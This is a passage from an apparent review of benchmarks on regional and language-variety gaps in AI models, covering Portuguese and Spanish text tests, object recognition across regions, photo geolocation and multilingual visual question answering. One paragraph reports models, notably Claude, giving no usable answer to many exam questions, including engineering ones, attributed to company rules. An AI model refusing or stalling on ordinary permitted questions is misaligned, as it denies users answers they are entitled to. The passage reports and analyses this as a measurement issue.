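For AMALIA this gives 1.96 × √(0.714 × 0.286 / 70) = 0.106, or about ±11 points, and for EuroLLM it gives ±12. The margin for the difference between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of the squared margins, here about 16 points. AMALIA scored 13 points higher, so the true difference could plausibly be anything from a 3-point deficit to a 29-point lead.

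This calculation is too pessimistic, because both models answered the same sentences and only those on which they disagreed can show that one is better. If AMALIA got every sentence right that EuroLLM did, plus nine more, the 9–0 split would be very unlikely between equally good models. If they disagreed on 25 sentences, the split would be 17–8, which happens fairly often by chance. AMALIA's lead passes the usual 5% test only if the models disagreed on 17 sentences or fewer. That is quite possible, since one was built from the other, but Simplício and colleagues report only the totals.

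The final AMALIA scored 67.1%, with three fewer sentences right than the fine-tuned version and six more than EuroLLM, so its lead over EuroLLM on this test is even less certain than the fine-tuned version's. The much larger lead over EuroLLM on P3B3 is better evidence that the extra training worked.

Gemma's result on PT-Completions doesn't depend on such details, since guessing is very unlikely to produce only 15 correct answers out of 70. The order of the options could matter more. The European word is option A in the published example, and the test's description suggests that it always is. If so, a model that tends to answer B would seem to prefer Brazilian Portuguese. Shuffling the options would prevent this, and using about 870 sentences would reduce the margin of error for a score like AMALIA's to ±3 points.

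### Linguistic knowledge and school exams

ALBA mostly tests knowledge of the language, and Brazilian phrasing lowers a model's score relatively little. Vieira and colleagues illustrate the ratings with two answers that explain "crocodile tears" in the same words. The answer with an example in European Portuguese gets a 5, and the answer with one in Brazilian Portuguese gets a 4, equivalent to 75 out of 100. The small models in the table above scored between 31 and 51, equivalent to average ratings of 2.3 to 3.0, so most of their lost points must come from wrong or incomplete answers.

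The models did worst on word games, where AMALIA scored 14.8, and on questions about sounds, rhyme and stress, where it scored 19.0. This problem is common in any language because models process text as tokens, without direct access to the letters inside them. AMALIA did better than Gemma 3 12B on proverbs and idioms (47.8 to 41.5) and on vocabulary, but worse on questions about national and regional varieties (48.3 to 52.8).

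Size made a much larger difference than specialization. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 91.0 on ALBA and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.1, about 40 points above the best small model. On the questions about varieties, they scored 98.3 and 96.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded the answers, but it gave GPT-5 a higher score than itself. When Vieira and colleagues tuned its instructions, its ratings differed from the experts' by about half a point on the five-point scale, far too little to explain a 40-point gap. In 2025, large commercial models could thus already answer ALBA's questions about the varieties almost perfectly.

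ALBA also offers little evidence that European text alone improves this knowledge. The fine-tuned AMALIA scored 37.1, slightly below EuroLLM's 38.5, and passed it only after the last stage of training.

The school exams test the Portuguese curriculum, and a model can do well on them without writing like a Portuguese student. Qwen 3 8B had the table's best scores on both exam measures, 82.8 and 77.3, even though it could barely write European Portuguese when told to. The judge for the written part probably overlooked Brazilian forms or gave them little weight, though nobody has checked which variety Qwen used in those answers. The large number of multiple-choice questions makes the scores precise to about ±2 points. AMALIA's 13-point gain over EuroLLM is certainly real, but its 1.7-point lead over Llama 3.1 8B may be chance.

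### Portuguese culture and refusals

Silva and colleagues run a public leaderboard for European Portuguese to which anyone can submit an open model. It combines ten benchmarks, nine of them translated from English. Two cover subjects that the researchers found in no earlier benchmark for Portuguese. Tuguesice-PT, the only one written from scratch, is about Portuguese culture. DoNotAnswer-PT, which is about safeguards, started as a machine translation that the researchers corrected by hand.

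Nine students wrote the candidate questions for Tuguesice-PT, and other annotators selected 327 of them. The questions don't name the country, just as two people who grew up in Portugal wouldn't when talking to each other. One is about the longest bridge, and another is about the country's northernmost city. A model that names a Brazilian bridge gets no credit, even if it could name the Portuguese one. Like PT-Completions, the test measures both which country a model defaults to and its knowledge.

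Scores were low. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model got 15.6%, Llama 8B got 9.8%, and Gervásio 8B, a version of Llama 8B fine-tuned on European Portuguese, got 11.3%. Silva and colleagues present Gervásio's lead over Llama as a benefit of Portuguese training, but the 8B models got 37 and 32 answers right, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 70-billion-parameter Gervásio got 30.8%.

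DoNotAnswer-PT consists of 939 requests that a model should decline, such as how to run a phishing scam. Llama 70B responded properly to 91.8% of them and Gervásio 70B to 86.0%, so the extra training may have weakened the safeguards somewhat. Both 8B versions scored 83.6%. The judge was Llama 3.3 70B, from the same family as the models it graded, and Silva and colleagues do not report comparing its verdicts with human ones.

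### Spanish words in 21 countries

In Portuguese, the country with the most speakers also has the most text, but this is not true of Spanish. Kawasaki estimates each country's share of Spanish text from a collection of web text sorted by country. Spain accounts for 48.8 billion of about 94 billion tokens, or 52%, though only about one in ten native speakers lives there.

Kawasaki tested ten models on 934 concepts for which everyday words differ between countries. The answers come from VARILEX, a database in which local linguists marked the words that predominate in each of 21 countries (counting Puerto Rico). For a car, VARILEX lists *coche* for Spain, and *auto*, *automóvil* and *coche* for Argentina. The prompt told the model that it was from a particular country, and then used one of two formats:

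- a yes-or-no question on whether the model usually uses a given word for the concept;
- a list of words from which the model picks all those it would use.

For the list format, the score starts from the overlap, which is the number of words that appear in both the model's selection and the database, divided by the number that appear in either. It then corrects for chance much as NPM does:

score = (overlap − overlap expected by chance) / (1 − overlap expected by chance)

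Suppose a model picks *auto* and *carro* for Argentina. Four different words appear among its picks and the correct answers, and only one appears in both, so the overlap is 0.25. Picking two of the six listed words for a car at random would give about the same overlap, so the score is 0. If the model picks *auto* and *automóvil*, the overlap is 0.67 and the score is 0.56.

Spain had the highest score for nine of the ten models in the list format and for eight in the yes-or-no format. Chile had the lowest score for every model in the list format. The table gives GPT-4o's results for some of the countries, along with the amount of web text and the distance between each country's vocabulary and Spain's (0 means identical).

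| Country | Yes-or-no score | List score | Web text (billion tokens) | Distance from Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 0.80 | 0.50 | 48.8 | 0 |
| Argentina | 0.74 | 0.46 | 12.8 | 0.58 |
| Mexico | 0.74 | 0.39 | 10.8 | 0.60 |
| Chile | 0.41 | 0.15 | 6.6 | 0.77 |
| Colombia | 0.75 | 0.30 | 4.9 | 0.85 |
| Costa Rica | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.79 |
| Equatorial Guinea | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.55 |

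Kawasaki suggests that Chile scores badly because its vocabulary is distinctive. That is hard to reconcile with Colombia and Costa Rica, which are further from Spain, have less web text and still score about twice as high in the list format. The models' scores for Chile are also strangely similar, between 0.125 and 0.152, whereas for Spain they range from 0.25 to 0.50. When strong and weak models do equally badly, faulty reference answers are a likely cause. Kawasaki acknowledges that database errors may contribute to the differences between countries. Asking Chileans some of the questions would settle whether the reference answers are wrong.

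Question format also had a large effect. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, answered "yes" so rarely that it recognized only 1.5% of the words in use, but it did reasonably well when picking from a list. It may have avoided "yes" because that meant claiming to be from Chile or Peru, not because it didn't know the words. For six of the ten models, the country rankings from the two formats barely resembled each other. Spain's lead appears in both formats and is the firmest result, but the order of the Latin American countries is not reliable.

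The study tests only judgments about words, not whether a model told to write for Mexico would use Mexican vocabulary. P3B3 tests this kind of writing for Portugal and Brazil.

### Spanish rankings that mix the varieties

*La Leaderboard* (Grandury, Aula-Blasco and colleagues, 2025) combines 66 datasets in Spanish, Catalan, Basque and Galician and reports results for 50 open models. A native speaker wrote, annotated or checked the material in every dataset. The 22 Spanish datasets include material from Spain, Mexico, Argentina, Chile and Uruguay, but Grandury and colleagues estimate that less than a quarter of it comes from Latin America.

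Each model gets one average score for Spanish, which could hide a sizable gap between varieties. If a quarter of the material were Latin American and a model did 10 points worse on it, the average would fall by only 2.5 points. The highest Spanish score in the published results was 64.1, for a compressed version of Qwen 2.5 32B. The ranking is a better measure of how well models do in Spain than in Latin America. Grandury and colleagues plan to add more Latin American material. Research groups have already donated tests in Quechua, Guarani, Nahuatl and other Indigenous languages, but the 2025 results don't include them.

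### Angola and Mozambique

No published test appears to measure how well language models write Angolan or Mozambican Portuguese, or whether they can distinguish either from the European and Brazilian varieties. Ferreira and colleagues say P3B3 could be extended to the Angolan, Mozambican and Cape Verdean varieties.

The closest thing to a test of Mozambican Portuguese is *AfriSenti* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2023), a collection of more than 110,000 tweets in 14 African languages, each labeled positive, negative or neutral. The Mozambican Portuguese part has 7,495 tweets, according to *UCAS-IIE-NLP at SemEval-2023 Task 12* (2023). A model trained only on Brazilian Portuguese could often label these tweets correctly.

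Other recent work on Angola and Mozambique covers their Bantu languages, which have even less written material. *ANGOFA* (2024) describes a model for five languages spoken in Angola, including Umbundu and Kimbundu. *Measuring the Cost of Variety Conflation in Multilingual MT Evaluation* (2026) adds three Mozambican languages to a translation benchmark and notes that Portuguese is the first language of only a minority in Mozambique.

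A test like PT-Completions would also be harder to write for Angolan and Mozambican Portuguese. Their norms are still developing, unlike the long-established standards of Portugal and Brazil, so linguists would first have to agree on which local forms count as correct.

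## Recognising objects and places in photographs

Photographs can test how well a model works across regions, with little interference from language. If a model recognizes stoves in London better than stoves in Bogotá, it has probably learned from too few pictures like the Colombian ones. Studies of this kind usually report the contrast between Europe, where models do best, and Africa, where they do worst. Figures for Latin America are harder to find, and in most of them the region ranks in the middle or slightly above it.

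### Commercial systems in 2019

*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) made this problem widely known but is now mainly of historical interest. It tested the image-recognition services of Microsoft, Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai as they stood in February 2019, and a sixth model trained only on public data.

The pictures came from Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of the same everyday things, such as soap, toothbrushes and roofs, in 264 homes across 54 countries. It also records each household's monthly consumption in US dollars, adjusted for local prices. DeVries and colleagues dropped abstract categories such as "most loved item", which left 20,455 pictures in 117 categories. Each system made five guesses per picture, and human annotators decided whether any was right.

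Accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for photos from homes with monthly incomes under $50 than for photos from homes with monthly incomes over $3,500. It was about 15 points lower for photos from Somalia or Burkina Faso than for photos from the United States. All six systems showed the same pattern across incomes, so a fault in one company's product can't explain it.

DeVries and colleagues suggest two reasons for these gaps. The same kind of object can look different, as when all six systems mistook soap from a home in Nepal for food. It can also appear in a different setting, like a toothbrush in a home without a bathroom. They trace both problems to the training data. Popular collections contain few photographs from Africa, India, China and Southeast Asia, and their makers found most of the pictures by searching the web in English. Searching for "wedding" in Hindi returns visibly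 different pictures, and searching in Portuguese presumably would too.

The study gives no figures for Latin America, which appears only on a world map coloured by accuracy. The map is a rough guide, since countries contributed only five homes on average. Some of the labels are also debatable. In poor households, an object labelled "refrigerator" can be a pot that keeps things cool, and a system that calls it a pot is marked wrong.

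### What "the Americas" means

Later studies report results for "the Americas", but the term covers different countries in different collections. In Dollar Street it means the whole continent, including the United States. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (Gustafson, Richards and colleagues, 2023) counts 3,655 pictures from the Americas but doesn't list the countries or give the Latin American share.

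*GeoDE* (Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues, 2023) is a newer collection of 61,940 pictures of 40 kinds of object, from stoves and dustbins to buses and religious buildings. The researchers paid more than 4,500 people around the world to take the pictures, at a cost of $1.08 each. The pictures are spread roughly evenly over six regions, including the Americas, which in GeoDE means Latin America. Those from the Americas come mainly from Argentina, Colombia and Mexico. The researchers also accepted pictures from other countries in the region, so some may be Brazilian, but they did not target Brazil or any other country where Portuguese is an official language.

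The two collections also differ in how hard their pictures are to recognise. Dollar Street's photographers recorded homes as they found them, while GeoDE's workers had to take a new, well-lit photo of a single unobstructed object that filled at least a quarter of the frame. GeoDE's workers also needed a phone that could run the collecting company's app, which probably excluded many of the poorest households. As expected from these differences, GeoDE produces smaller gaps between regions than Dollar Street.

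### Latin America in GeoDE

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested two models. OpenAI released the first, CLIP, in 2021 after training it on 400 million pictures paired with text. Given a picture, CLIP can choose the best match from any list of names. The other model learned its categories from part of ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labeled pictures that has long been the standard for measuring progress in object recognition. The table gives the percentage of pictures that each model recognized.

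| Region | CLIP | ImageNet model |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 85.8 | 69.9 |
| Americas (Latin America) | 84.4 | 68.6 |
| West Asia | 84.0 | 69.4 |
| Southeast Asia | 81.9 | 67.3 |
| East Asia | 79.9 | 63.3 |
| Africa | 78.7 | 62.7 |

Latin America ranks second for CLIP, 1.4 points behind Europe, and third for the ImageNet model, 1.3 points behind. Both gaps are about a fifth of Africa's. The ImageNet figures come from about 2,000 test pictures per region, so each has a margin of error of about 2 points, and that model may do equally well in Latin America and Europe.

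An average over 40 objects can hide large regional differences for individual objects. CLIP recognized 95% of the stoves from the Americas but only 67% of those from East Asia. To see how many objects have a real regional difference, Ramaswamy and colleagues randomly split each object's pictures into six groups 500 times and measured how much accuracy varied between the groups. For 31 of the 40 objects, accuracy in at least one real region fell outside the range expected by chance. With a stricter threshold that accounts for running 40 tests, the number was 21.

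Replacing about three-quarters of the ImageNet model's training pictures with GeoDE pictures raised accuracy in the Americas from 68.6% to 89.1%. Accuracy in Europe rose by almost as much, from 69.9% to 90.0%, even though ImageNet already contained plenty of European pictures, so most of the gain must come from training and testing on photographs taken under the same rules. Africa gained 24.0 points, about four more than Europe, and that difference is a better estimate of how much regional variety itself contributed. On 13 kinds of object from Dollar Street, whose photographers followed no such rules, average accuracy rose from 60% to 69%.

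### Income or geography

Poor countries have more poor households, so differences in accuracy between regions could be due to income. To test this, DeVries and colleagues looked at only the 2,221 Dollar Street pictures from India. Accuracy still tended to rise with household income, and they concluded that both income and location affect accuracy.

Gustafson and colleagues sorted the Dollar Street pictures by region and by three levels of household income:

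| Region | Pictures | Low income | Medium income | High income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 3,864 | 55% | 37% | 7% |
| Asia | 11,459 | 12% | 76% | 12% |
| The Americas | 3,655 | 9% | 57% | 33% |
| Europe | 2,898 | 0% | 50% | 50% |

CLIP's accuracy, counting a picture as correct if the right name was among its five best guesses, was 25.7 points lower for low-income than for high-income homes. A rough calculation shows how much of the regional gaps this could explain. Suppose that medium-income homes fall exactly halfway, 12.9 points below the high-income ones, and that region makes no difference. Europe's average would then be 6.4 points below the high-income level:

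0.50 × 0 + 0.50 × 12.9 = 6.4

The same calculation gives 9.7 for the Americas, 12.8 for Asia and 19.0 for Africa. Based on income alone, the Americas would be about 3 points behind Europe, and Africa about 13 points behind.

If anything, this calculation overstates the role of income. More than half of the low-income pictures come from Africa, so the 25.7 points also include any difficulty with African pictures that has other causes. The calculation also treats the Americas as one group. Homes in the United States probably supply many of the high-income pictures, so a group of only Latin American homes would be poorer and, by the same reasoning, more than 3 points behind Europe.

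To find out what goes wrong, Gustafson and colleagues had annotators compare about 14,000 pictures with three typical examples of the same object and mark how each one differed, for instance in color, texture or lighting. They then measured how much more common each difference was among the pictures that a model got wrong:

error ratio = (share among mistakes − share among all pictures) / share among all pictures

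In the Americas, unusually small objects were the feature most associated with CLIP's mistakes, followed by pictures with several objects. Small objects were 120% more common among misrecognised pictures than among all pictures, a ratio of 1.2. The same two features ranked highest in Europe, where the ratio for small objects was 2.8. In Africa, the top features were unusual texture (1.6), partly hidden objects (0.9) and dark lighting (0.8).

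CLIP's mistakes in the Americas thus resemble its mistakes in Europe, and have more to do with how the photographer framed the picture than with unfamiliar-looking objects. This is less certain for Latin America because the Americas group includes the United States. The three features linked to mistakes in Africa were also the ones most associated with mistakes in low-income homes everywhere. GeoDE excludes two of them by requiring good light and unobstructed objects.

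Disagreement about labels doesn't seem to cause the gaps. Gustafson and colleagues asked people in several countries, including Brazil, to judge the 2,476 pictures whose labels the first annotators had disputed. People from a picture's region rejected its label 49% of the time, and people from elsewhere rejected it 47% of the time.

### Whether progress on ImageNet helped

Models improved greatly on ImageNet between 2012 and the early 2020s. In *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) asked whether people around the world benefited equally. They compared the ImageNet scores of 98 old and new models with the same models' results on Dollar Street and GeoDE.

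Models with higher ImageNet accuracy also did better on Dollar Street, but each extra point on ImageNet brought only about half a point there. It brought about 1.4 points on three tests that use unusual pictures, such as sketches. Accuracy on Dollar Street rose almost twice as fast for photos from Europe as for photos from Africa, so the gap between the two regions more than tripled from the weakest model to the best. On GeoDE, the gap had no significant relation to ImageNet accuracy.

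The tripling is real but can mislead, because a very weak model gets little right anywhere and so can't have a large gap. If a model's accuracy rises from 10% in Europe and 5% in Africa to 50% and 35%, the gap triples from 5 to 15 points, yet accuracy in Africa rises from half of Europe's to 70% of it. The change is much smaller between good models of different generations. The ResNets, a family of networks dating from 2015, had an average gap of 14.5 points on Dollar Street, and the best CLIP model had a gap of 17.0. On GeoDE, the gaps were 5.0 and 6.5 points. These results don't show that the newer models had closed the gap, but it didn't triple among models in practical use.

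Richards and colleagues' method of matching labels probably adds to the gap. Most of the 98 models can output only ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so the study matched each Dollar Street label to one of these. A model is marked correct on a picture of salt only if it outputs "salt shaker", and on a picture of a home only if it outputs "manufactured home", an American type of prefabricated house. It gets no credit for recognising a bag of salt in a Peruvian kitchen. CLIP avoids this problem because it can choose among the original labels, but its gap was still large.

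In one of their own experiments, they took a model trained on ImageNet and retrained only its last layer, which turns what the network has detected into a category, on Dollar Street pictures. Accuracy on other Dollar Street pictures rose from 23.5% to 76.8%, and the gap between regions fell from 17.1 to 5.5 points. Such a large gain from retraining one layer suggests that the model could already tell most of the objects apart but lacked the right names for them. The retrained model also did better on GeoDE, whose pictures it had not seen, and the regional gap there fell from 4.9 to 1.6 points.

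Richards and colleagues report no separate figure for the Americas, but accuracy there must fall between Africa's, which was the lowest, and Europe's, which was the highest.

### Brazil in Meta's private data

Brazil is near the bottom in one comparison. In *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models*, Singh, Gustafson and colleagues (2022) trained a model at Meta to predict the hashtags on 3.6 billion public Instagram pictures, then tested it on pictures from around the world.

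On Dollar Street, the researchers found the familiar pattern of higher accuracy in the United States and Europe than in most other countries. They suspected that the collection itself might be part of the reason, so they repeated the test on a private Meta collection of several million pictures with known countries of origin. The gaps there were much smaller. Accuracy was between 65% and 70% in all 15 countries, and was lowest in Brazil and Japan.

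Singh and colleagues also compared the countries category by category. For each pair of countries, they counted the categories in which accuracy in one was less than 80% of accuracy in the other. For example, a category that the model recognizes 80% of the time in the United States and 60% in Egypt would count, because 60 is 75% of 80. Egypt and Nigeria did worst on this measure, rather than Brazil and Japan, and for some pairs of countries as many as 35% of the categories fell below the 80% threshold.

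The two results can both be true if the countries' pictures show different things. Suppose the model recognises 80% of food pictures and 55% of street scenes in every country. A country where 70% of the pictures show food would score 72.5%, and one where half do would score 67.5%. That 5-point gap is as large as the whole range in Meta's data, even though the model recognises each kind of picture equally well in both countries. Brazil's low position may therefore reflect what Brazilians photograph. The category comparison is fairer because it compares pictures of the same kind.

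Language is another possible reason. Meta chose its hashtags from those that users in the United States had posted, and Singh and colleagues expected the model to do worse in countries where people don't speak English. Brazil and Japan fit that explanation, but Nigeria, where English is the official language, doesn't.

Singh and colleagues report 63.3% accuracy on the whole private collection, which can't be right if every country scored at least 65%. Outsiders can't check this because they don't have access to the collection. A gap of about 5 points is probably the right order of magnitude, but Brazil's exact place in the ranking is uncertain.

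### Vision-language models on cultural pictures

The models discussed so far date from 2023 or earlier and were built mainly to label images. Current vision-language models are trained on far more data and can reason about images, so the older results are a poor guide to how well a model from late 2026 would recognise a stove in Bogotá.

*CultureVLM* (2025) tested models on pictures of cultural subjects from more than 100 countries, with questions on recognising the subject, knowing about it and reasoning about the scene. LLaVA 1.5 7B, a small open model from 2023, scored 63.3% on the Americas, 57.2% on Europe, 55.6% on Africa and 53.8% on Asia. GPT-4o, a much stronger model from 2024, scored between 88.7% and 90.9% on every continent, with 90.9% on both the Americas and Europe.

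The gap between continents evidently shrank as models improved, at least on this test. Some of the narrowing may be because accuracy can't vary much between continents when a model gets nine answers in ten right. The figure for the Americas again combines Latin America with the United States, so it could hide lower accuracy in Latin America.

### Guessing the place and time of a photograph

Identifying the country where a photograph was taken is harder than naming the objects in it and depends more on local knowledge. *TimeSpot* (Wasi, Ridoy and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,455 photographs from 80 countries, chosen to avoid famous landmarks and pictures with a lot of text. A model has to infer the country, coordinates, season, month and local time from clues such as vegetation, buildings and shadows.

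Gemini 2.5 Flash in its reasoning mode was the best model at naming the country, scoring 77.6%, compared with 67.9% for graduates in geology and geography and 46.0% for undergraduates. The models were much weaker at estimating the time. The best model came within an hour of the correct time for 33.7% of the pictures, compared with 57.9% for the graduates.

The table shows how often models named the right country for pictures from Latin America, with Spain and the United States for comparison. The last column averages ten models of very different quality. The picture counts are estimates based on the gaps between possible scores.

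| Country | Pictures | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 20 | 90% | 75% | 61% |
| Peru | 20 | 75% | 60% | 54% |
| Brazil | 10 | 90% | 60% | 49% |
| Colombia | 30 | 67% | 60% | 44% |
| Ecuador | 20 | 85% | 70% | 42% |
| Mexico | 30 | 57% | 47% | 38% |
| Argentina | 40 | 80% | 55% | 35% |
| Uruguay | 10 | 30% | 40% | 13% |
| Bolivia | 10 | 20% | 30% | 10% |
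| Spain | 20 | 90% | 65% | 64% |
| United States | 196 | 94% | 90% | 85% |

Wasi and colleagues sort South American countries into three tiers, with Chile and Brazil at the top, Argentina, Colombia and Peru in the middle, and Bolivia and Uruguay at the bottom. This ranking holds for Gemini, but on the ten-model average Peru is ahead of Brazil, and Argentina is well behind Ecuador, which is in none of the tiers. Brazil appears to have only about ten pictures, so one more mistake would lower its score by about 10 points. If Gemini got 9 of 10 right, its true accuracy on Brazil could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 98%. Only the weak results for Bolivia and Uruguay are clear enough to trust with so few pictures.

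One proposed explanation for the ranking is that models do well on coastal cities, which people photograph often, and badly in the high Andes, where the light and vegetation are unusual. This may be true of Bolivia, but Uruguay is low-lying and has a long coast. A simpler explanation for Uruguay is that it looks like Argentina, its larger neighbor, and a model that can't tell them apart will tend to answer "Argentina". In one published example, a model made this mistake and also confused sunrise with sunset, which made its estimate of the time wrong by about 11 hours.

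Such default answers also inflate the score for the United States. A model that answers "United States" whenever it is unsure about a North American street is right every time the street is American, but loses points on Canada and Mexico.

Adding up the pictures allows a comparison that Wasi and colleagues don't make. Latin America here has about 240 pictures, covering 13 countries and Puerto Rico.

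| Model | United States | Latin America | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 72% | 76% |
| GLM-4.5V | 89% | 65% | 67% |
| GPT-5-mini | 90% | 61% | 66% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 92% | 49% | 47% |

(GLM-4.5V is an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI.)

The Latin American scores are based on 240 pictures and have margins of error of about 6 points, so none of the four models is clearly worse on Latin America than on the rest of the world outside the United States. All four score 22 to 43 points higher on the United States. Default answers probably explain some of that lead, but hardly all of it.

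The breakdowns behind these figures contain at least one error. Wasi and colleagues report that all ten models got every autumn picture wrong, and they treat this as a serious weakness. But GPT-5-mini named the right season for 58.4% of all the pictures, and its correct answers for spring, summer and winter add up to only about 45%, so it must have recognized autumn fairly often. A mismatch between "fall" and "autumn" in the scoring could explain the zero scores. The country figures have no apparent inconsistency of this kind, and the estimated picture counts for North America add up exactly to the published total of 326.

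## Questions and captions about images in Portuguese and Spanish

Some tests give a vision-language model a picture and ask it to answer a question about it or describe it. A wrong answer may mean that the model misread the picture, misunderstood the Portuguese or Spanish, or didn't know the fact. Researchers can separate some of these causes by changing one thing at a time. Asking the question again without the picture shows how much the picture contributed. Asking the same question about the same picture in English and in Portuguese shows how much the model's accuracy depends on the language.

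### Exam questions with pictures

*Kaleidoscope* (Salazar, Fernández Burda and colleagues, 2025) contains 20,911 multiple-choice questions from real exams in 18 languages, none of them translated. About 55% include an image, usually a drawing or diagram. The table gives the accuracy of eight of the models tested on the image questions. Random guessing would get 25% right.

| Model | English | Portuguese | Spanish |
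|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.2 | 83.8 | 77.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 63.2 | 83.4 | 78.5 |
| GPT-4o | 64.5 | 81.0 | 78.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 53.8 | 73.3 | 72.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 7B | 36.4 | 59.2 | 57.8 |
| Aya Vision 32B | 33.0 | 58.8 | 55.5 |
| Pangea 7B | 27.9 | 51.0 | 49.4 |
| Molmo 7B | 27.0 | 47.6 | 47.8 |

All the models scored higher in Portuguese and Spanish than in English, by 14 to 26 points, almost certainly because the exams differ. The English questions include puzzles from an Indian entrance exam for design courses, while the Portuguese set covers eleven school and university subjects. Scores vary greatly by subject. Claude answered 93.4% of the sociology questions with images correctly, but only 44.4% of the mathematics ones.

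M3Exam, another collection of real exam questions, gives the opposite result. Nyandwi, Song and colleagues (2025) tested eight small open models on it in *Grounding Multilingual Multimodal LLMs With Cultural Knowledge*, and all eight scored lower in Portuguese than in English. Pangea 7B scored 18 points lower in Portuguese than in English on M3Exam but 23 points higher on Kaleidoscope. Both tests use different questions in each language, so these differences don't measure a language gap.

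The English scores in the table also leave out questions for which a model gave no usable answer. Claude gave none for 42% of the English image questions and GPT-4o for 34%, compared with 0% and 5% in Portuguese. Counting these questions as wrong would lower Claude's English score to 36.9%. Salazar and colleagues attribute most of these failures to company rules on health questions, but in their breakdown by subject, Claude failed to answer 22.4% of the engineering questions and only 1.2% of the medical ones.

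### How much the picture contributes

All eleven models tested on Kaleidoscope did better on questions without images. Averaged over languages, GPT-4o fell from 72.4% on text-only questions to 55.2% on image questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro from 73.5% to 55.7%, and Molmo, which was weak at both, from 35.1% to 31.4%. (The paper's text puts GPT-4o's drop at 10.3 points, but that figure subtracts its score on the whole test, not its score on the image questions.)

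Part of the drop occurs because the two averages cover different languages. Nepali and Telugu, two of the harder languages for the models, have only image questions. Without them, GPT-4o's drop shrinks from 17.2 points to 14.6. The remaining drop could reflect harder subjects rather than trouble with images, because the two sets contain different questions.

Taking the picture away from the same questions is a cleaner test. Salazar and colleagues did this with Qwen 2.5 VL 7B:

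| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question and its picture | 36.9% |
| The question and a random picture | 33.5% |
| The question alone | 33.5% |

The right picture added only 3.4 points. Without any picture the model still did 8.5 points better than guessing.

One of the Spanish questions shows how that can happen. It comes with a table of a puppy's weight over its first four months, and asks how the weight changed from one month to the next. The options are a loss of 1,500 grams, a loss of 2,600, a gain of 1,100 and a gain of 3,300. Puppies grow, so a model that can't see the table can rule out the two losses. The question also gives the puppy's weight at one month, 1,500 grams, which makes a gain of 3,300 unlikely.

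The small effect of the picture may mean that many questions can be partly answered from their text, or that this fairly weak model makes poor use of images. Running the same control on one of the stronger models would help to decide between these explanations, because the score of a model that reads diagrams well should drop much more without them.

### The same picture in two languages

xMMMU, a set of 300 university-level questions with images, exists in English and in machine translations into six languages, including Portuguese. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Vision Fails as a Universal Bridge*, used it to test two sizes of LLaVA 1.5. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 35.2% in English and 33.7% in Portuguese, and the 13-billion version scored 34.8% and 37.0%. With 300 questions each score has a margin of error of about 5 points, so these differences could easily be chance.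 The scores are also so low that a real language gap would have little room to appear.

Du and colleagues also examined how the model's representations of text and images change across its layers, which process both together. Within the first five layers, the representation of non-English text moved close to that of the equivalent English text. The parts representing the image began to correspond to the names of objects only after about layer 20. Replacing the image with random noise hardly changed how the early layers processed the text.

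They conclude that the model extracts meaning from the image too late to use it in interpreting the question. If so, a photograph of a bus does little to help a weak model understand the word *ônibus*. They then trained the model to extract that meaning earlier. This raised the 7-billion-parameter version's Portuguese score from 33.7% to 39.2%, but the 13-billion-parameter version gained only 0.3 points. The explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence that the fix helps Portuguese in particular.

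### Questions that local people wrote

For *CVQA*, Romero, Lyu and colleagues (2024) recruited people who knew particular places well to provide pictures and questions tied to those places. Exam diagrams, by contrast, look much the same everywhere. The dataset has 10,374 multiple-choice questions from 30 countries, including Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador, Mexico and Uruguay. Contributors used their own photographs where possible, wrote each question in the local language and translated it into English by hand. Another person from the same country then checked it.

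The subjects include food, clothes, transport, landmarks and celebrities. One Ecuadorian question asks for the name of a monument in Quito (the Virgin of El Panecillo), and a Mexican one asks where the Aztec sun stone is on display.

Contributors were told to write questions that could not be answered without the picture. For a photograph of Ecuador's Mama Negra festival, they could ask "In which month is this celebration held?" but not "In which month is the celebration of the Mama Negra held?", because a model could answer the second from the text alone. Asking both versions would be a useful control. If a model fails only when the festival is unnamed, the problem is recognizing the festival, and if it fails both times, the problem is recalling the date.

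CVQA has every question in both English and a local language, so it can measure the language gap directly. LLaVA 1.5 7B answered 60.7% of the Brazilian questions correctly in English and 51.2% in Portuguese. Across all countries, its accuracy fell from 49.6% in English to 35.5% in the local languages. The commercial models of 2024 had almost no gap. GPT-4o scored 75.4% in English and 74.3% in the local languages, and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored slightly higher in the local languages than in English. GPT-4o still missed a quarter of the questions in either language, so most of its mistakes must come from failing to recognize what is in the picture or not knowing the place.

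Du and colleagues report LLaVA's scores by country on questions in Spanish or Portuguese. The question counts come from *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025).

| Country | Questions | LLaVA 1.5 7B | LLaVA 1.5 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 318 | 67.0 | 70.4 |
| Chile | 234 | 60.7 | 62.0 |
| Brazil | 284 | 57.4 | 63.4 |
| Colombia | 241 | 56.4 | 61.4 |
| Argentina | 265 | 54.3 | 57.4 |
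| Ecuador | 362 | 53.6 | 53.6 |
| Mexico | 323 | 48.3 | 51.1 |
| Uruguay | 315 | 43.5 | 39.7 |

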